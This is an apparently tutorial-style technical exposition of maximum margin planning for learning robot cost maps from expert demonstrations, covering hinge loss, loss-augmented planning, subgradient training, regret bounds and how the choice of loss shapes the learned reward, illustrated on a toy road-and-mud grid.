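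As in an ordinary support vector machine, a slack ζᵢ for each training map allows for imperfect demonstrations. The problem is to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ min over μ of (wᵀFᵢ − lᵢᵀ)μ + ζᵢ for every map i,

where N is the number of maps and λ sets the price of large weights. At the optimum, each slack equals the structured hinge loss:

ζᵢ = wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min over μ of (wᵀFᵢ − lᵢᵀ)μ.

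The hinge loss can never be negative, because the expert's path is one of the candidates and has a loss of zero. Substituting this expression for ζᵢ removes the constraints and leaves one function of w to minimise. The function is convex because each path's augmented cost is linear in w, the minimum of linear functions is concave, and the hinge loss subtracts that minimum. Osa and colleagues follow the same steps in their survey. If each map offered only two paths, with a Hamming loss of 0 for one and 1 for the other, the result would be the ordinary binary support vector machine.

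On the toy map, any λ below about 0.25 gives zero slack and the weights (5/3, 3.5). A larger λ can do harm. With λ = 1, the optimum is (0.75, 0.75), which gives mud the same weight as road, so the planned path goes straight through the mud. These smaller weights reduce the regularization term by more than the 2.75 they add in hinge loss.

In the original formulation, Ratliff and colleagues also allow each map its own factor βᵢ and let the slack enter either as it is or squared. In their experiments, they divided each slack by the length of the expert's path and squared the result. Dividing by length stops long demonstrations from dominating short ones.

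### Why a small hinge loss means a good path

The robot will follow the path that the planner returns on the cost map without the loss subtracted. As with words, the task loss of that path is never larger than the hinge loss, because the path costs no more than the expert's and is one of the paths included in the hinge loss's minimum.

So if the hinge loss on a training map is below 1, the planned path doesn't enter any cell off the expert's path. But the bound can be loose. With the weights (1, 2), the planner returns the expert's path, so the task loss is 0, but the hinge loss is 2.

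### Making bad paths cheaper during training

The program subtracts the loss, which lowers the cost of places the robot should avoid, because adding it could leave mistakes uncorrected. With the weights (1, 1), the real costs are 4 for the expert's path, 3 for path B and 7 for path C, so the robot drives through the mud. Adding the loss would raise path B to 5 and path C to 12. The planner would then return the expert's path, and training would stop with the mistake still in place. Subtracting the loss lowers path B to 1, and the planner returns it with a hinge loss of 3.

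In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues compare the subtraction to a handicap. The expert's path must have the lowest cost even after the subtraction lowers the costs of the other paths, and the subtraction is largest for the paths that differ most from the expert's. At the weights (5/3, 3.5), the subtraction exactly cancels the expert's lead, so all three paths have a cost of 6.67 on the augmented map. Without the subtraction, the expert's path has a cost 2 lower than path B's and 5 lower than path C's. These margins give some protection when the terrain on a new map differs slightly from the terrain in training.

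A new map normally has no expert's path, so there is no loss field to subtract. Even when there is an expert's path, the robot should not use the loss field. In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues drew loss-augmented paths on maps that had an expert's path but were kept out of training. These paths were generally worse than those planned with the learned costs alone, as expected, because the augmented map makes the wrong places attractive.

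### The compact quadratic program

Repeated calls to a planner are one way to handle the minimum over paths. Ratliff and colleagues also wrote the whole problem as one quadratic program of moderate size that uses no planner.

Suppose each state x has a number v(x), where v is 0 at the goal and no step lowers v by more than the step's augmented cost. Adding up the steps of any path from the start to the goal then shows that the path's augmented cost is at least v(start). By the duality theorem of linear programming, the largest such lower bound equals the lowest augmented cost of any path. The bound is largest when v(x) is the lowest augmented cost of getting from x to the goal, which planners call the value function.

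The program can therefore replace the minimum over paths with a search for suitable numbers. In costs, it minimises the same objective over w, the slacks and the values vᵢ together, subject to

wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ sᵢᵀvᵢ + ζᵢ for every map i

vᵢ(x) ≤ (wᵀFᵢ − lᵢᵀ)(x, a) + Σₓ′ pᵢ(x′ | x, a) vᵢ(x′) for every map i, state x and action a

where sᵢ is the starting distribution and pᵢ the transition probabilities. These inequalities are the Bellman constraints, the standard linear-programming description of an MDP. On the toy map with the weights (5/3, 3.5), the values along path B fall from 6.67 at the start to 4.17 and 1.67 on the mud cells and 0 at the goal. The value at the start equals the cost of the expert's path, so the slack is zero.

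The number of constraints now grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs instead of the number of paths. On the 20-by-20 grid where the robot moves only right or down, 760 inequalities, one for each possible step, replace more than 35 billion. Marginals give a similar reduction in handwriting recognition, and both reductions require features and losses that split into small parts.

The program is still too large for real maps. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with moves to eight neighbours needs a million values and nearly eight million inequalities. Each training map adds its own values and inequalities, and the solver must handle them all together because the maps share the same w. The program is at least as hard as the linear program for a single MDP, and specialised algorithms such as A* are usually much faster than solving that linear program. A* can also skip most of a map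 when the goal is near. Ratliff and colleagues report that their planner-based training often quickly solved problems too large even to write down for a general quadratic solver. They therefore trained by calling the planner repeatedly, and these calls could also have supplied the constraints for a cutting-plane algorithm.

### When subtracting the loss makes costs negative

The fastest planners can't always use the augmented map unchanged, because they don't allow negative costs, and a cell's augmented cost is negative when its cost is lower than its loss. This problem doesn't arise in handwriting recognition, because the Viterbi algorithm works through a fixed number of letters and gives the right answer whatever the signs of the costs.

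Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly extends the lowest-cost partial path and stops when that path has reached the goal. This is safe only if further steps cannot lower a path's cost. On the toy map with r = 0.6 and m = 0.8, the augmented costs are −0.2 for mud and −0.4 for road cells off the expert's path. The algorithm follows path B to the goal at a total cost of 0.2. Path C has reached only its first cell, at a cost of 0.6, so the algorithm stops and returns path B. But the rest of path C would have brought its total down to −0.8. The program therefore computes a hinge loss of 2.2 instead of the true 3.2, and bases its correction on path B instead of path C.

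A* has the same weakness. To save time, it also relies on a lower bound on the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the goal multiplied by the lowest cost per unit of distance. When some costs are negative, a long detour may be cheaper than the direct route, so distance no longer gives a useful bound.

On a map where the robot can only move forward, a slower planner that works backwards from the goal solves the problem exactly. On most maps the robot can also turn round, and then a worse problem appears. If a cycle has a negative augmented cost, every lap lowers the total further. The minimum over paths is minus infinity and the hinge loss is infinite. No finite slack can absorb such a violation. The objective is therefore finite only if every cycle that the robot can reach, and from which it can still get to the goal, costs at least as much as its loss:

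wᵀFκ ≥ lᵀκ

where κ counts the visits in one lap. The Bellman constraints contain this condition already. Adding them up around a cycle cancels all the values and leaves the statement that the cycle's augmented cost is at least zero.

If the robot could shuttle between two road cells off the expert's path, each lap would add 2r to the path's cost and 2 to its loss, so r would have to be at least 1 to keep the objective finite. The solution r = 5/3 meets this condition, but the zero weights that the 2006 algorithm starts with do not. Training on a map with cycles therefore needs either positive starting weights or a discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 acts like a 1% chance that the run ends at each step, which limits the expected number of visits to 100 and keeps the objective finite for any weights.

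Another possibility is to forbid the robot to visit a cell twice. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues restrict the candidates to acyclic paths when they discuss planners such as A*. The minimum is then always finite, but finding the cheapest path without repeated cells is NP-hard when a map has negative cycles, so no known algorithm is fast on every large map. When all augmented costs are positive, the restriction is harmless because the cheapest path never repeats a cell.

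### Keeping the costs positive

The 2006 paper proposes two ways to prevent negative costs when costs are linear. If all the features are non-negative, the learner can set any negative weight to zero after each update. This still allows costs of zero, while A* needs every cost to be strictly positive. The learner can instead constrain the cost of each state-action pair separately. It repeatedly finds the constraint that the weights violate most and moves them just far enough to satisfy it. *Learning to Search* uses a fixed positive constant as the minimum cost in these constraints.

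That paper also introduces LEARCH ("learning to search"), a later version of the method that learns the logarithm of the cost. Exponentiating the result gives every cell a positive cost, and lowering the logarithm only moves that cost closer to zero. In an experiment comparing LEARCH with linear costs, Ratliff and colleagues kept the linear costs positive by raising any that fell below a minimum value.

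All these remedies apply to the real cost map, but the planner in training runs on the augmented one. LEARCH subtracts the loss field after exponentiating. It starts with a cost of 1 everywhere, so under the Hamming loss the cells off the expert's path begin with an augmented cost of 0. The first update may push some of them below 0, because lowering the cost of road on the expert's path also lowers the cost of similar road elsewhere on the map.

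To guarantee that Dijkstra's algorithm and A* find the worst violation, every real cost must therefore exceed the largest entry of the loss field, not just zero. For the Hamming loss, every cell must cost more than 1, as it does in the toy solution. Any positive cost map can be scaled up to meet this condition, but the larger weights then incur a larger penalty.

Replacing negative entries of the augmented map with zero is simpler, but it breaks the bound on the task loss. With r = 0.6 and m = 0.8, the planner would again return path B, now at a cost of 0.6, and the hinge loss would be 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. This is less than the task loss of path B, which is 2, and the robot also takes path B on the real map.

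## How is the cost function trained, and what is guaranteed?

The maximum margin planning objective is convex, but its slope can change abruptly at weights where two paths tie for the lowest loss-augmented cost. Gradient descent needs a slope at every point, so Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to convex functions with these kinks.

### What one planner call reveals

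Let c(w) be the objective. A subgradient of c at w is any vector g for which

c(w′) ≥ c(w) + gᵀ(w′ − w) for every w′.

The right side describes a flat surface that touches the objective at w and never rises above it. Only the gradient meets this condition where the objective is smooth, but at a kink many vectors do, and the method may use any of them.

One planner call per map is enough to find a subgradient. The hinge loss on map i is the largest value, over all paths μ, of

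wᵀFᵢ(μᵢ − μ) + lᵢᵀμ.

The loss-augmented planner returns the path μᵢ* that attains this maximum at w. At any other weights w′, the hinge loss is at least as large as the same expression for μᵢ*, because the maximum covers every path. Going from w to w′ changes that expression by (w′ − w)ᵀFᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*), so Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*) fits the definition. Averaging over the N maps and adding the gradient of the regulariser gives

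g = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*) + λw.

For each map, the sum includes the difference between the expert's feature totals and those of the loss-augmented path. Training doesn't require differentiating the planner, so its code can stay a black box. The 2006 experiments squared the slack, which multiplies each map's difference by twice its hinge loss, so larger violations cause larger corrections.

### The algorithm

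1. Choose starting weights w. The 2006 listing starts from zero.
2. For each training map, compute the cost map wᵀFᵢ, subtract the loss field lᵢ, and run the planner to get μᵢ*.
3. Add up the features along the expert's path and along the planner's path, and compute g.
4. Replace w with w − αₜg, where αₜ is the step size for round t.
5. If the new weights break a constraint, such as a minimum cost for every cell, project them back onto the allowed set.
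6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The projection can be approximate. Ratliff and colleagues require only that it not move the weights further from any allowed point, so repeatedly correcting the most violated constraint is enough.

To build in prior knowledge, the 2006 paper suggests penalising the distance from a hand-made w₀ instead of from zero, which replaces λw with λ(w − w₀) in the update. A designer can instead require one area to cost at least twice as much as another, which the paper also suggests. The units of the features matter too, because a feature with ten times the range of another needs only a tenth of the weight to change costs as much, so the regulariser favours it. For non-linear costs, Ratliff and colleagues use boosting. Each round fits a new function that is positive along the planner's path and negative along the expert's, then adds it to the cost or to the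 cost's logarithm.

### Fourteen updates on the toy map

On the toy map, the expert's path has feature totals (4, 0), path B has (1, 2) and path C has (7, 0). The run below starts from zero weights with a step size of 0.5 and leaves out the regulariser and the projection. The map has no cycles, so a planner that works backwards from the goal can handle the negative costs.

| Round | Weights (road, mud) | Augmented cost: expert's | Augmented cost: B | Augmented cost: C | Planner returns | Hinge loss | New weights |
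|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | −5 | C | 5 | (1.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0) | 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 | B | 6.5 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −5 | C | 5 | (1.5, 1) |
| 4 | (1.5, 1) | 6 | 1.5 | 5.5 | B | 4.5 | (0, 2) |

When the planner returns path C, the subgradient is (4, 0) − (7, 0) = (−3, 0), and the update raises the road weight by 1.5. When it returns path B, the subgradient is (3, −2), and the update lowers the road weight by 1.5 and raises the mud weight by 1. Each update corrects only for the path the planner returned, so the road weight jumps back and forth while the mud weight climbs.

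The hinge loss rises in round 2. This is normal because, as Ratliff and colleagues point out, the subgradient method is not strictly a descent method. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich warn in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* that, on a function with kinks, searching for the best step in each round can leave the weights stuck at a point that is not optimal. They instead fix the step sizes in advance and keep the best weights found during the run.

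After 14 updates, the weights reach (3, 6). The planner then returns the expert's path even on the augmented map, so the subgradient is zero and training stops. These weights satisfy every margin but are much larger than the optimal (5/3, 3.5). This run could never reach the optimum, because the road weight changes in steps of 1.5 and can only be a multiple of 1.5.

The regulariser multiplies the weights by 1 − αλ in every round, so they shrink from (3, 6) until some margin fails again and they make another jump. With a constant step, the weights keep moving around the optimum without settling. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller, but steps that shrink too fast stop the weights before they reach the optimum. For example, steps of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1. No hinge-loss subgradient on this map is longer than 3.61, so with these steps the weights could never get further than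 3.61 from zero, and the optimum is 3.88 away. The steps must therefore tend to zero while their sum grows without limit. Ratliff and colleagues often use r/(t + m) or r/√(t + m), where r sets the overall size and m controls how quickly the steps shrink at first.

### What the step size guarantees

With a constant step α of at most 1/λ, and subgradients no longer than C in a region around the optimum w*, Ratliff and colleagues prove that

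‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + αC²/λ.

The first term shrinks by the same factor in every round, which is called linear convergence. The second term remains, so the theorem only guarantees that the weights come within √(αC²/λ) of the optimum. The introduction of the 2006 paper mentions linear convergence without this restriction.

On the toy map with λ = 0.1, C is about 4. A step of 0.5 gives a radius of 8.9, which is not a useful guarantee because the zero vector is already within 3.88 of the optimum. A step of 0.01 reduces the radius to 1.3, but the first term takes almost 700 rounds to halve. Steps proportional to 1/t remove this trade-off and converge to the optimum itself, but more slowly than linearly.

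### Learning one map at a time

The same update works online. For each new map i, the learner plans a path with its current weights, sees the expert's path, and makes one update with step size 1/(λi). An expert might correct a robot's routes this way during a drive.

A standard measure of online learning is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Ratliff and colleagues bound the total task loss of the planned paths. If some w* satisfies every margin on all n maps, their theorem gives

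total task loss ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖²

and, with λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖w*‖√n),

total task loss ≤ ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

If no weights satisfy every margin, the total hinge loss of w* is added to the right side of the bound. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the bound on total loss by about 13, so the bound on average loss falls by a factor of more than 7. Setting λ requires knowing n and ‖w*‖ in advance.

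The theorem depends on a loss that grows with the size of the mistake. Ratliff and colleagues note that if every wrong path had a loss of 1, the bound would be much weaker and would scale with the size of the domain. The hinge loss would then limit only the number of wrong paths, and each could be wrong in every cell.

### Does the bound hold as printed?

The two formulas don't match. With the stated λ, both terms of the first formula equal ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so their sum is twice the printed limit. The 2007 paper repeats the discrepancy.

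The source of the proof settles which formula is right. Hazan, Kalai and colleagues, in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*, prove that online gradient descent has a regret of at most (G²/2H) ln(n + 1), where G limits the length of every gradient and H is the minimum curvature, here λ. The regulariser also carries a factor of one half. Keeping both halves gives

total task loss ≤ G²(1 + ln n)/(2λ) + nλ‖w*‖²/2.

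When G = 1, substituting the stated λ into this expression gives the printed result, so the final formula is correct in that case and the line before it is merely loose.

The assumption that G = 1 is a bigger problem. Ratliff and colleagues assume that the features in each state have a norm of at most 1, but the gradient contains the difference between the feature totals of two whole paths. On the toy map, every cell's feature vector has length 1, while the differences between paths have lengths 3 and 3.61. Suppose the expert crosses a 20-by-20 grid on road, and another path is all mud except for the start and goal, the only cells the two paths share. Their totals then differ by 37 road cells and 37 mud cells, so the difference vector has length 52. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the length is about 2,800. The gradient also includes λw, which can be as long as the feature difference, so G may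 be twice these values.

With the best choice of λ, the limit is G‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), which grows in proportion to G. Dividing all the features by a constant makes G smaller but doesn't lower the limit, because the weights must grow by the same factor to keep the margins.

The 2006 paper says that its regret does not depend on the size of the policy, which is true only in a limited sense. The bound contains neither the number of cells nor the number of paths, so adding unused terrain around the same routes does not raise the bound, but longer routes do. Dividing by path length, as in the 2006 experiments, would largely remove the dependence on route length, since it keeps the feature differences bounded if the competing paths are not much longer than the expert's. The theorem would then limit the loss per step of the expert's path.

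Even with the right G, the bound is loose. If the learner were trained repeatedly on the toy map, the bound on its average loss would take about 200 repetitions to fall below 5, the largest loss any path on the map can have. The run above needed 14 updates.

### From seen maps to new ones

An online bound also says something about maps that the learner has never seen, provided that all the maps are independent draws from the same distribution. Let w̄ be the average of the weight vectors used over n rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, Ratliff and colleagues show, the expected task loss of w̄ on a new map is at most

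(average hinge loss during training) + √((2/n) ln(1/δ)).

Each hinge loss in the average is computed with the weights the learner had before it saw that map's expert path. With 1,000 maps and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.08.

That figure assumes losses between 0 and 1. For a loss that counts cells, the second term needs a factor equal to the largest possible hinge loss, so that term also depends on path length. The bound removes the logarithm of output length that appears in Taskar and colleagues' theorem, but the loss in their theorem is the share of wrong letters, which never exceeds 1. Dividing the path loss by path length makes the two results easier to compare.

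The guarantee applies to the average of the weights over all training iterations, but the 2006 algorithm returns the final weights. The guarantee also assumes that the maps are independent, and maps from consecutive stretches of one drive are unlikely to be.

### If the expert really is optimising

A total loss that grows like √n is the best possible for online learning with arbitrary linear losses. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that a learner can do better when the expert's choice is optimal under fixed hidden weights, because the choice then carries extra information about those weights. Each demonstration rules out all weights under which another available route would have had a lower cost.

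For this version of the problem, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, limit the total regret to a multiple of the number of features d, however many rounds there are. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) lowers this to a multiple of √d, which no learner can improve on by more than a constant factor, but its method is too slow to use. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then achieve √d with one planner call per round and a modest amount of arithmetic. Their limit is less than 13√d, so with 100 features the total regret always stays below 130.

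These algorithms replace the plain subgradient step with one whose length depends on its direction. They keep a matrix that records which directions in feature space earlier rounds explored, and they take longer steps in new directions than in familiar ones. Gupta and colleagues also undo an entry in this matrix once the weights have moved far from their values when the entry was made.

The older bound is still relevant because these results concern a different quantity, regret, which is the extra cost of the learner's route under the expert's hidden weights. If two very different routes have nearly the same cost under those weights, the learner can keep choosing the wrong one, adding almost no regret while its task loss keeps growing. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) comes closer to what a robot designer wants. Under further conditions, it guarantees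 a finite number of mistakes when the options have whole-number coordinates, as the feature totals of the toy map do.

The new bounds also require the options to be scaled to lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. For routes, this restricts the features of the whole path, which the 2006 theorem does not do. The bounds assume hidden weights as well, whereas maximum margin planning does not. Gupta and colleagues relax this assumption slightly, since their expert only has to do at least as well as the learner's suggestion by the expert's own standard.

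### The perceptron leaves out the loss

Michael Collins's structured perceptron (2002) is older than maximum margin planning and uses almost the same update. Joachims and colleagues class both as stochastic subgradient methods. The perceptron plans on the real cost map, without subtracting a loss, and has no regulariser. Its objective on map i is

wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min over μ of wᵀFᵢμ,

which is zero as soon as the expert's path is among the cheapest.

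Zero weights achieve this immediately, and adding a regulariser would make them the unique optimum. In practice, the perceptron's answer is whatever weights it has when the updates stop. Starting from the weights (1, 1) on the toy map with a step of 0.1, it makes one update, to (0.7, 1.2). The expert's path now costs 2.8 and path B costs 3.1, so training ends with a difference of 0.3, whereas maximum margin planning would require 2. On the handwriting data, Ratliff and colleagues found that the perceptron overfitted quickly and made more errors on new words.

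### Faster ways to the same optimum

In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues compared subgradient training with CPLEX, a commercial solver for quadratic programs, on a task of labelling laser scans. The subgradient method took about 65 minutes to beat the solver's best objective value, roughly as long as the solver had taken. A variant that rescales each step using past subgradients, much like the direction-dependent methods above, needed about 15 minutes. The plain method's advantage was that it needed less memory. The training set of 30,000 points, out of 20 million available, was near the limit of what CPLEX could handle.

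Speed aside, the method is awkward to use. In *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs*, Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues (2012) say that its performance is very sensitive to the step sizes and that it gives no clear sign of when to stop. Their algorithm fixes both problems without requiring anything new from the planner.

With a single training map, a subgradient step is

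w ← (1 − αλ)w + αλ · F(μ* − μ₁)/λ,

where μ₁ is the expert's path. The new weights are a weighted average of the old ones and a target computed from the planner's path. This is also a step of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm on the dual problem, with αλ as the weight of the target. The dual is a smooth quadratic function, so a short formula gives the best step. On the toy map, the first step from zero should be 0.556 instead of 0.5, which takes the road weight directly to its optimal value of 5/3. The next step, with λ = 0.1, moves the weights to about (0.09, 1.00), so the best steps still zigzag.

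The dual also provides a stopping rule. Any dual solution gives a lower bound on the objective, and training can stop when the duality gap, the difference between the current objective and that bound, is small enough. The learner can compute this gap without knowing the minimum. At zero weights on the toy map, the gap is 5, slightly more than the 4.25 by which the objective exceeds its minimum.

With many maps, the block-coordinate version picks one at random, calls the planner once, and updates only that map's share of the weights. Cutting-plane training makes the same planner calls but re-optimises over all the paths found so far. The table gives the number of calls needed to get within ε of the optimum, ignoring constants. R is the norm of the largest feature difference between two whole paths, so long routes slow down all these methods.

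| Method | Planner calls | Step size | Stopping test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes (Joachims and colleagues) | nR²/(λε) | None needed | Duality gap |
| Stochastic subgradient | R²/(λε), times logarithms | Chosen in advance | None |
| Block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe | R²/(λε) | Computed | Duality gap, for one extra pass |

In experiments on two sequence-labelling tasks and on matching words between languages, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues found that their method usually reached a low objective first, especially in the first few passes and with a small λ. Its advantage in test error was less clear. A subgradient variant that averages its weights, giving later rounds more influence, sometimes predicted slightly better despite having the worst objective value. A robot designer who cares about the routes rather than the objective may gain less from a better solver than the table suggests.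 *A Multi-Plane Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Training Structural SVMs* (2014) describes a method suited to slow planners, which reuses the results of earlier planner calls so that fewer are needed.

Pillutla, Roulet and colleagues, in *A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models*, smooth out the kinks in the objective by replacing the single worst output with a weighted blend of the K worst. On the toy map at the weights (1.5, 3), paths B and C tie with an augmented cost of 5.5. An ordinary update has to pick one of them and moves the road weight up or down by 1.5. An equal blend of the two has the subgradient (0, −1), and a step of 0.5 leads to (1.5, 3.5), very close to the optimum.

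Smoothing the objective allows faster algorithms, whose number of calls grows with 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. A hundredfold gain in accuracy then takes about ten times as many calls rather than a hundred. But each call must now return the K best paths. This takes about K times as long for methods like Viterbi's, while a search like A* can keep running until it has found K paths. Pillutla and colleagues describe their results on finding names in text and locating objects in images as competitive with the subgradient and Frank-Wolfe methods, though the theory would suggest a larger advantage.

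## How does the choice of loss decide which reward is learned?

On the toy map, the expert's path of four road cells is optimal whenever the cost of mud is at least 1.5 times the cost of road. Maximum margin planning returns a mud-to-road cost ratio of 2.1 because the Hamming loss is 2 for path B, which goes through the mud, and 5 for path C, the longer road.

Suppose another loss assigns these paths the values L_B and L_C. If λ is small enough for every margin to hold, the smallest weights are r = L_C/3 for road and m = (L_B + L_C)/2 for mud, so

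m/r = 1.5 × (1 + L_B/L_C).

A designer can therefore get any ratio above 1.5 by choosing the loss. The demonstration rules out only the ratios below 1.5.

### What each loss field penalises

The Hamming field puts a loss of 1 on every cell off the expert's path, whether the cell is a ditch or the other lane of the same road. Path C, a harmless detour of five cells, therefore has 2.5 times the loss of path B, which crosses two cells of mud. As a result, L_B/L_C is only 0.4, and the learned penalty for mud is relatively low.

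This field also doesn't count the expert's cells that a path misses. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) uses an identity that solves this problem. (Inverse optimisation is the branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions.) If no path visits a cell twice, the number of cells on either the expert's path or another path, but not both, is the length of the expert's path, plus the number of cells the other path visits off it, minus the number it visits on it. The loss field is then 1 off the expert's path and −1 on it, with the length of the expert's path added to the total as a constant, so an ordinary planner can still search with it. Path B visits two cells off the expert's path and misses three on it, so its loss is 5. Path C has a loss of 7, and the ratio rises to 2.6.

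Ratliff and colleagues report "somewhat better performance" in 2006 from smoothing the Hamming loss so that nearby paths are also acceptable, but they give no figures. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe a field that rises gradually from 0 on the expert's path towards 1 far away, and say that it helps when the demonstrations are noisy. A cell at distance d from the nearest point of the expert's path has a loss of

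1 − exp(−d²/σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the loss rises. (The printed formula omits the minus sign in the exponent, without which the loss would be negative.) The paper also averages this loss over the planned path. An average is not a sum over visits, so a planner cannot search with it directly. Dividing by the length of the expert's path, which is fixed, avoids the problem.

With σ equal to two cells, the loss is 0.22 one cell away from the expert's path and 0.63 two cells away. The effect on the toy map depends on how far the alternatives lie from the expert's path. If path C's detour is one cell away and the mud of path B is two cells away, the ratio is 3.2. If the distances are swapped, the ratio is 1.7. Smoothing assumes that a path close to the expert's is nearly as good. This is reasonable when the expert's hand wobbled while drawing the line. It is wrong when the expert drove along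 the edge of a bog to avoid it, because a path just inside the bog still gets a small loss.

A third kind of field penalises any action that differs from the expert's in a state the expert visits. A path incurs a loss of 1 each time it leaves the expert's path, however far it goes afterwards. Paths B and C each leave once, so both have a loss of 1 and the ratio is 3.0. Every wrong path leaves the expert's path at least once, so this field comes close to requiring the same margin over all of them. A loss of exactly 1 for every wrong path gives the same answer on the toy map, but it can't be written as a sum of losses for individual visits. Finding the worst violation would therefore require the lowest-cost path other than the expert's, which an ordinary planner does not return.

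Designers can also use the loss to express what they already know. Ratliff and colleagues suggest marking certain state-action pairs as poor choices, so that the learner must keep a large margin over paths that use them. If each mud cell has a loss of 3 instead of 1, path B has a loss of 6 and the ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.3.

This works only if the features distinguish the marked cells from good ones. Suppose one road cell on path C is a weak bridge, and the designer gives it a loss of 5, which brings the loss of path C to 9. The features describe the bridge as ordinary road, so the learner can't raise its cost without raising the cost of all road, which goes from 1.67 to 3. The cost of mud rises proportionally less, so the ratio of mud cost to road cost falls to 1.8, and the planner becomes more likely to send the robot through mud.

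### Different rewards on a new map

The table also includes a margin equal to the distance between each path's feature totals and the expert's. Path B differs from the expert's path by (−3, 2), which has length 3.61, and path C differs by (3, 0), which has length 3. The last column shows whether the robot chooses five road cells or two mud cells on a new map. It takes the road if the ratio is above 2.5.

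| Loss | L_B | L_C | Road cost | Mud cost | Ratio | Route on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 2 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.50 | 2.1 | Mud |
| Hamming, counting missed cells | 5 | 7 | 2.33 | 6.00 | 2.6 | Road |
| Smoothed, detour close and mud further away | 1.26 | 1.11 | 0.37 | 1.19 | 3.2 | Road |
| Smoothed, mud close and detour further away | 0.44 | 3.16 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.7 | Mud |
| Different action, or 1 for every wrong path | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.0 | Road |
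| Hamming, with 3 for each mud cell | 6 | 5 | 1.67 | 5.50 | 3.3 | Road |
| Feature distance | 3.61 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.30 | 3.3 | Road |

All seven rewards reproduce the demonstration, and each satisfies its own margins exactly, so the training map is not enough to tell which of them sends the robot into the mud on the next map.

### The scale of the loss

Multiplying the whole loss field by ten does not change the ratio L_B/L_C. As long as every margin still holds, the weights grow tenfold and the robot drives as before. When training allows slack, the regulariser also affects which reward is learned.

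Let h(u) be the average hinge loss at weights u with the original loss field. If the field is k times as large, the hinge loss at the weights ku is k·h(u), because both the costs and the losses have grown by the same factor. The objective at ku is therefore

k·h(u) + (λ/2)k²‖u‖² = k [h(u) + (kλ/2)‖u‖²].

So training with the larger loss gives k times the weights that the original loss would give with kλ in place of λ. Dividing λ by k cancels this change in regularization, leaving only a harmless factor of k in the weights.

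Rescaling the loss without adjusting λ can change the robot's route. If each wrong cell counts 10 instead of 1 and λ stays at 0.1, the learned weights are ten times the solution for λ = 1, which sends the robot through the mud. Tsochantaridis and colleagues warn that margin rescaling requires careful calibration of the loss against the features. Tuning λ on maps kept out of training handles this calibration, provided that nothing else fixes the size of the weights.

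A minimum cost per cell does fix the scale of the weights. Suppose every cell must cost at least 1 and each wrong cell has a loss of only 0.1. Without the minimum, the weights would be 0.17 for road and 0.35 for mud, the usual ratio of 2.1. With it, road costs 1, and mud needs to cost only 1.6 for path B to cost 0.2 more than the demonstrated path, a margin equal to its loss. The ratio falls to 1.6, which is barely enough to keep the robot out of the mud. Changing λ cannot restore the ratio to 2.1, because the minimum now sets the cost of road.

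A prior estimate of the weights has a similar effect. If the regulariser penalises the distance from the designer's estimate, w₀ = (1, 3), instead of from zero, the full Hamming loss still gives (1.67, 3.5). Halving the loss makes the required margins small enough for w₀ to satisfy them all, so the learner returns w₀, with a ratio of 3. Here the size of the loss determines how far the demonstrations can move the learned weights from w₀.

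Classical inverse optimisation relies on the guess alone. According to Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, its most common objective is to find the parameters closest to a prior estimate that make the observed decision optimal. Researchers were using this method to estimate link costs in a network from shortest paths as early as 1992. Without a margin, however, the observed decision tends to only tie with an alternative. From the prior (1, 1), the closest weights under which the expert's path is optimal are about (0.77, 1.15). Their ratio is exactly 1.5, so path B ties with the expert's path and the planner may return either.

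### When distant paths dominate training

Tsochantaridis and colleagues raise a more serious objection to margin rescaling. The required margin grows with the loss, so an output with a very large loss can determine the slack even if it scores far below the correct output. If the scores represent log-probabilities, training may concentrate on outputs that are exponentially less likely than the correct one.

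On the toy map, for example, the loss-augmented planner returns path C at the weights (1, 2). If costs are negative log-probabilities, the expert's path is 20 times as likely as path C but only about 2.7 times as likely as path B, so the learner corrects for the less likely of the two. These weights would satisfy slack rescaling, which requires the expert's path to have a lead of 1 over every other path.

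The problem gets worse when a distant route is almost as good as the expert's. Suppose the map has another road, path D, that is five cells long and meets the expert's path only at the goal. Path D has a Hamming loss of 4 but only one more road cell than the expert's path, so the weight on road must be at least 4. The smallest weights become (4, 7), which lowers the ratio of mud to road to 1.75, closer to the edge of what the demonstration allows.

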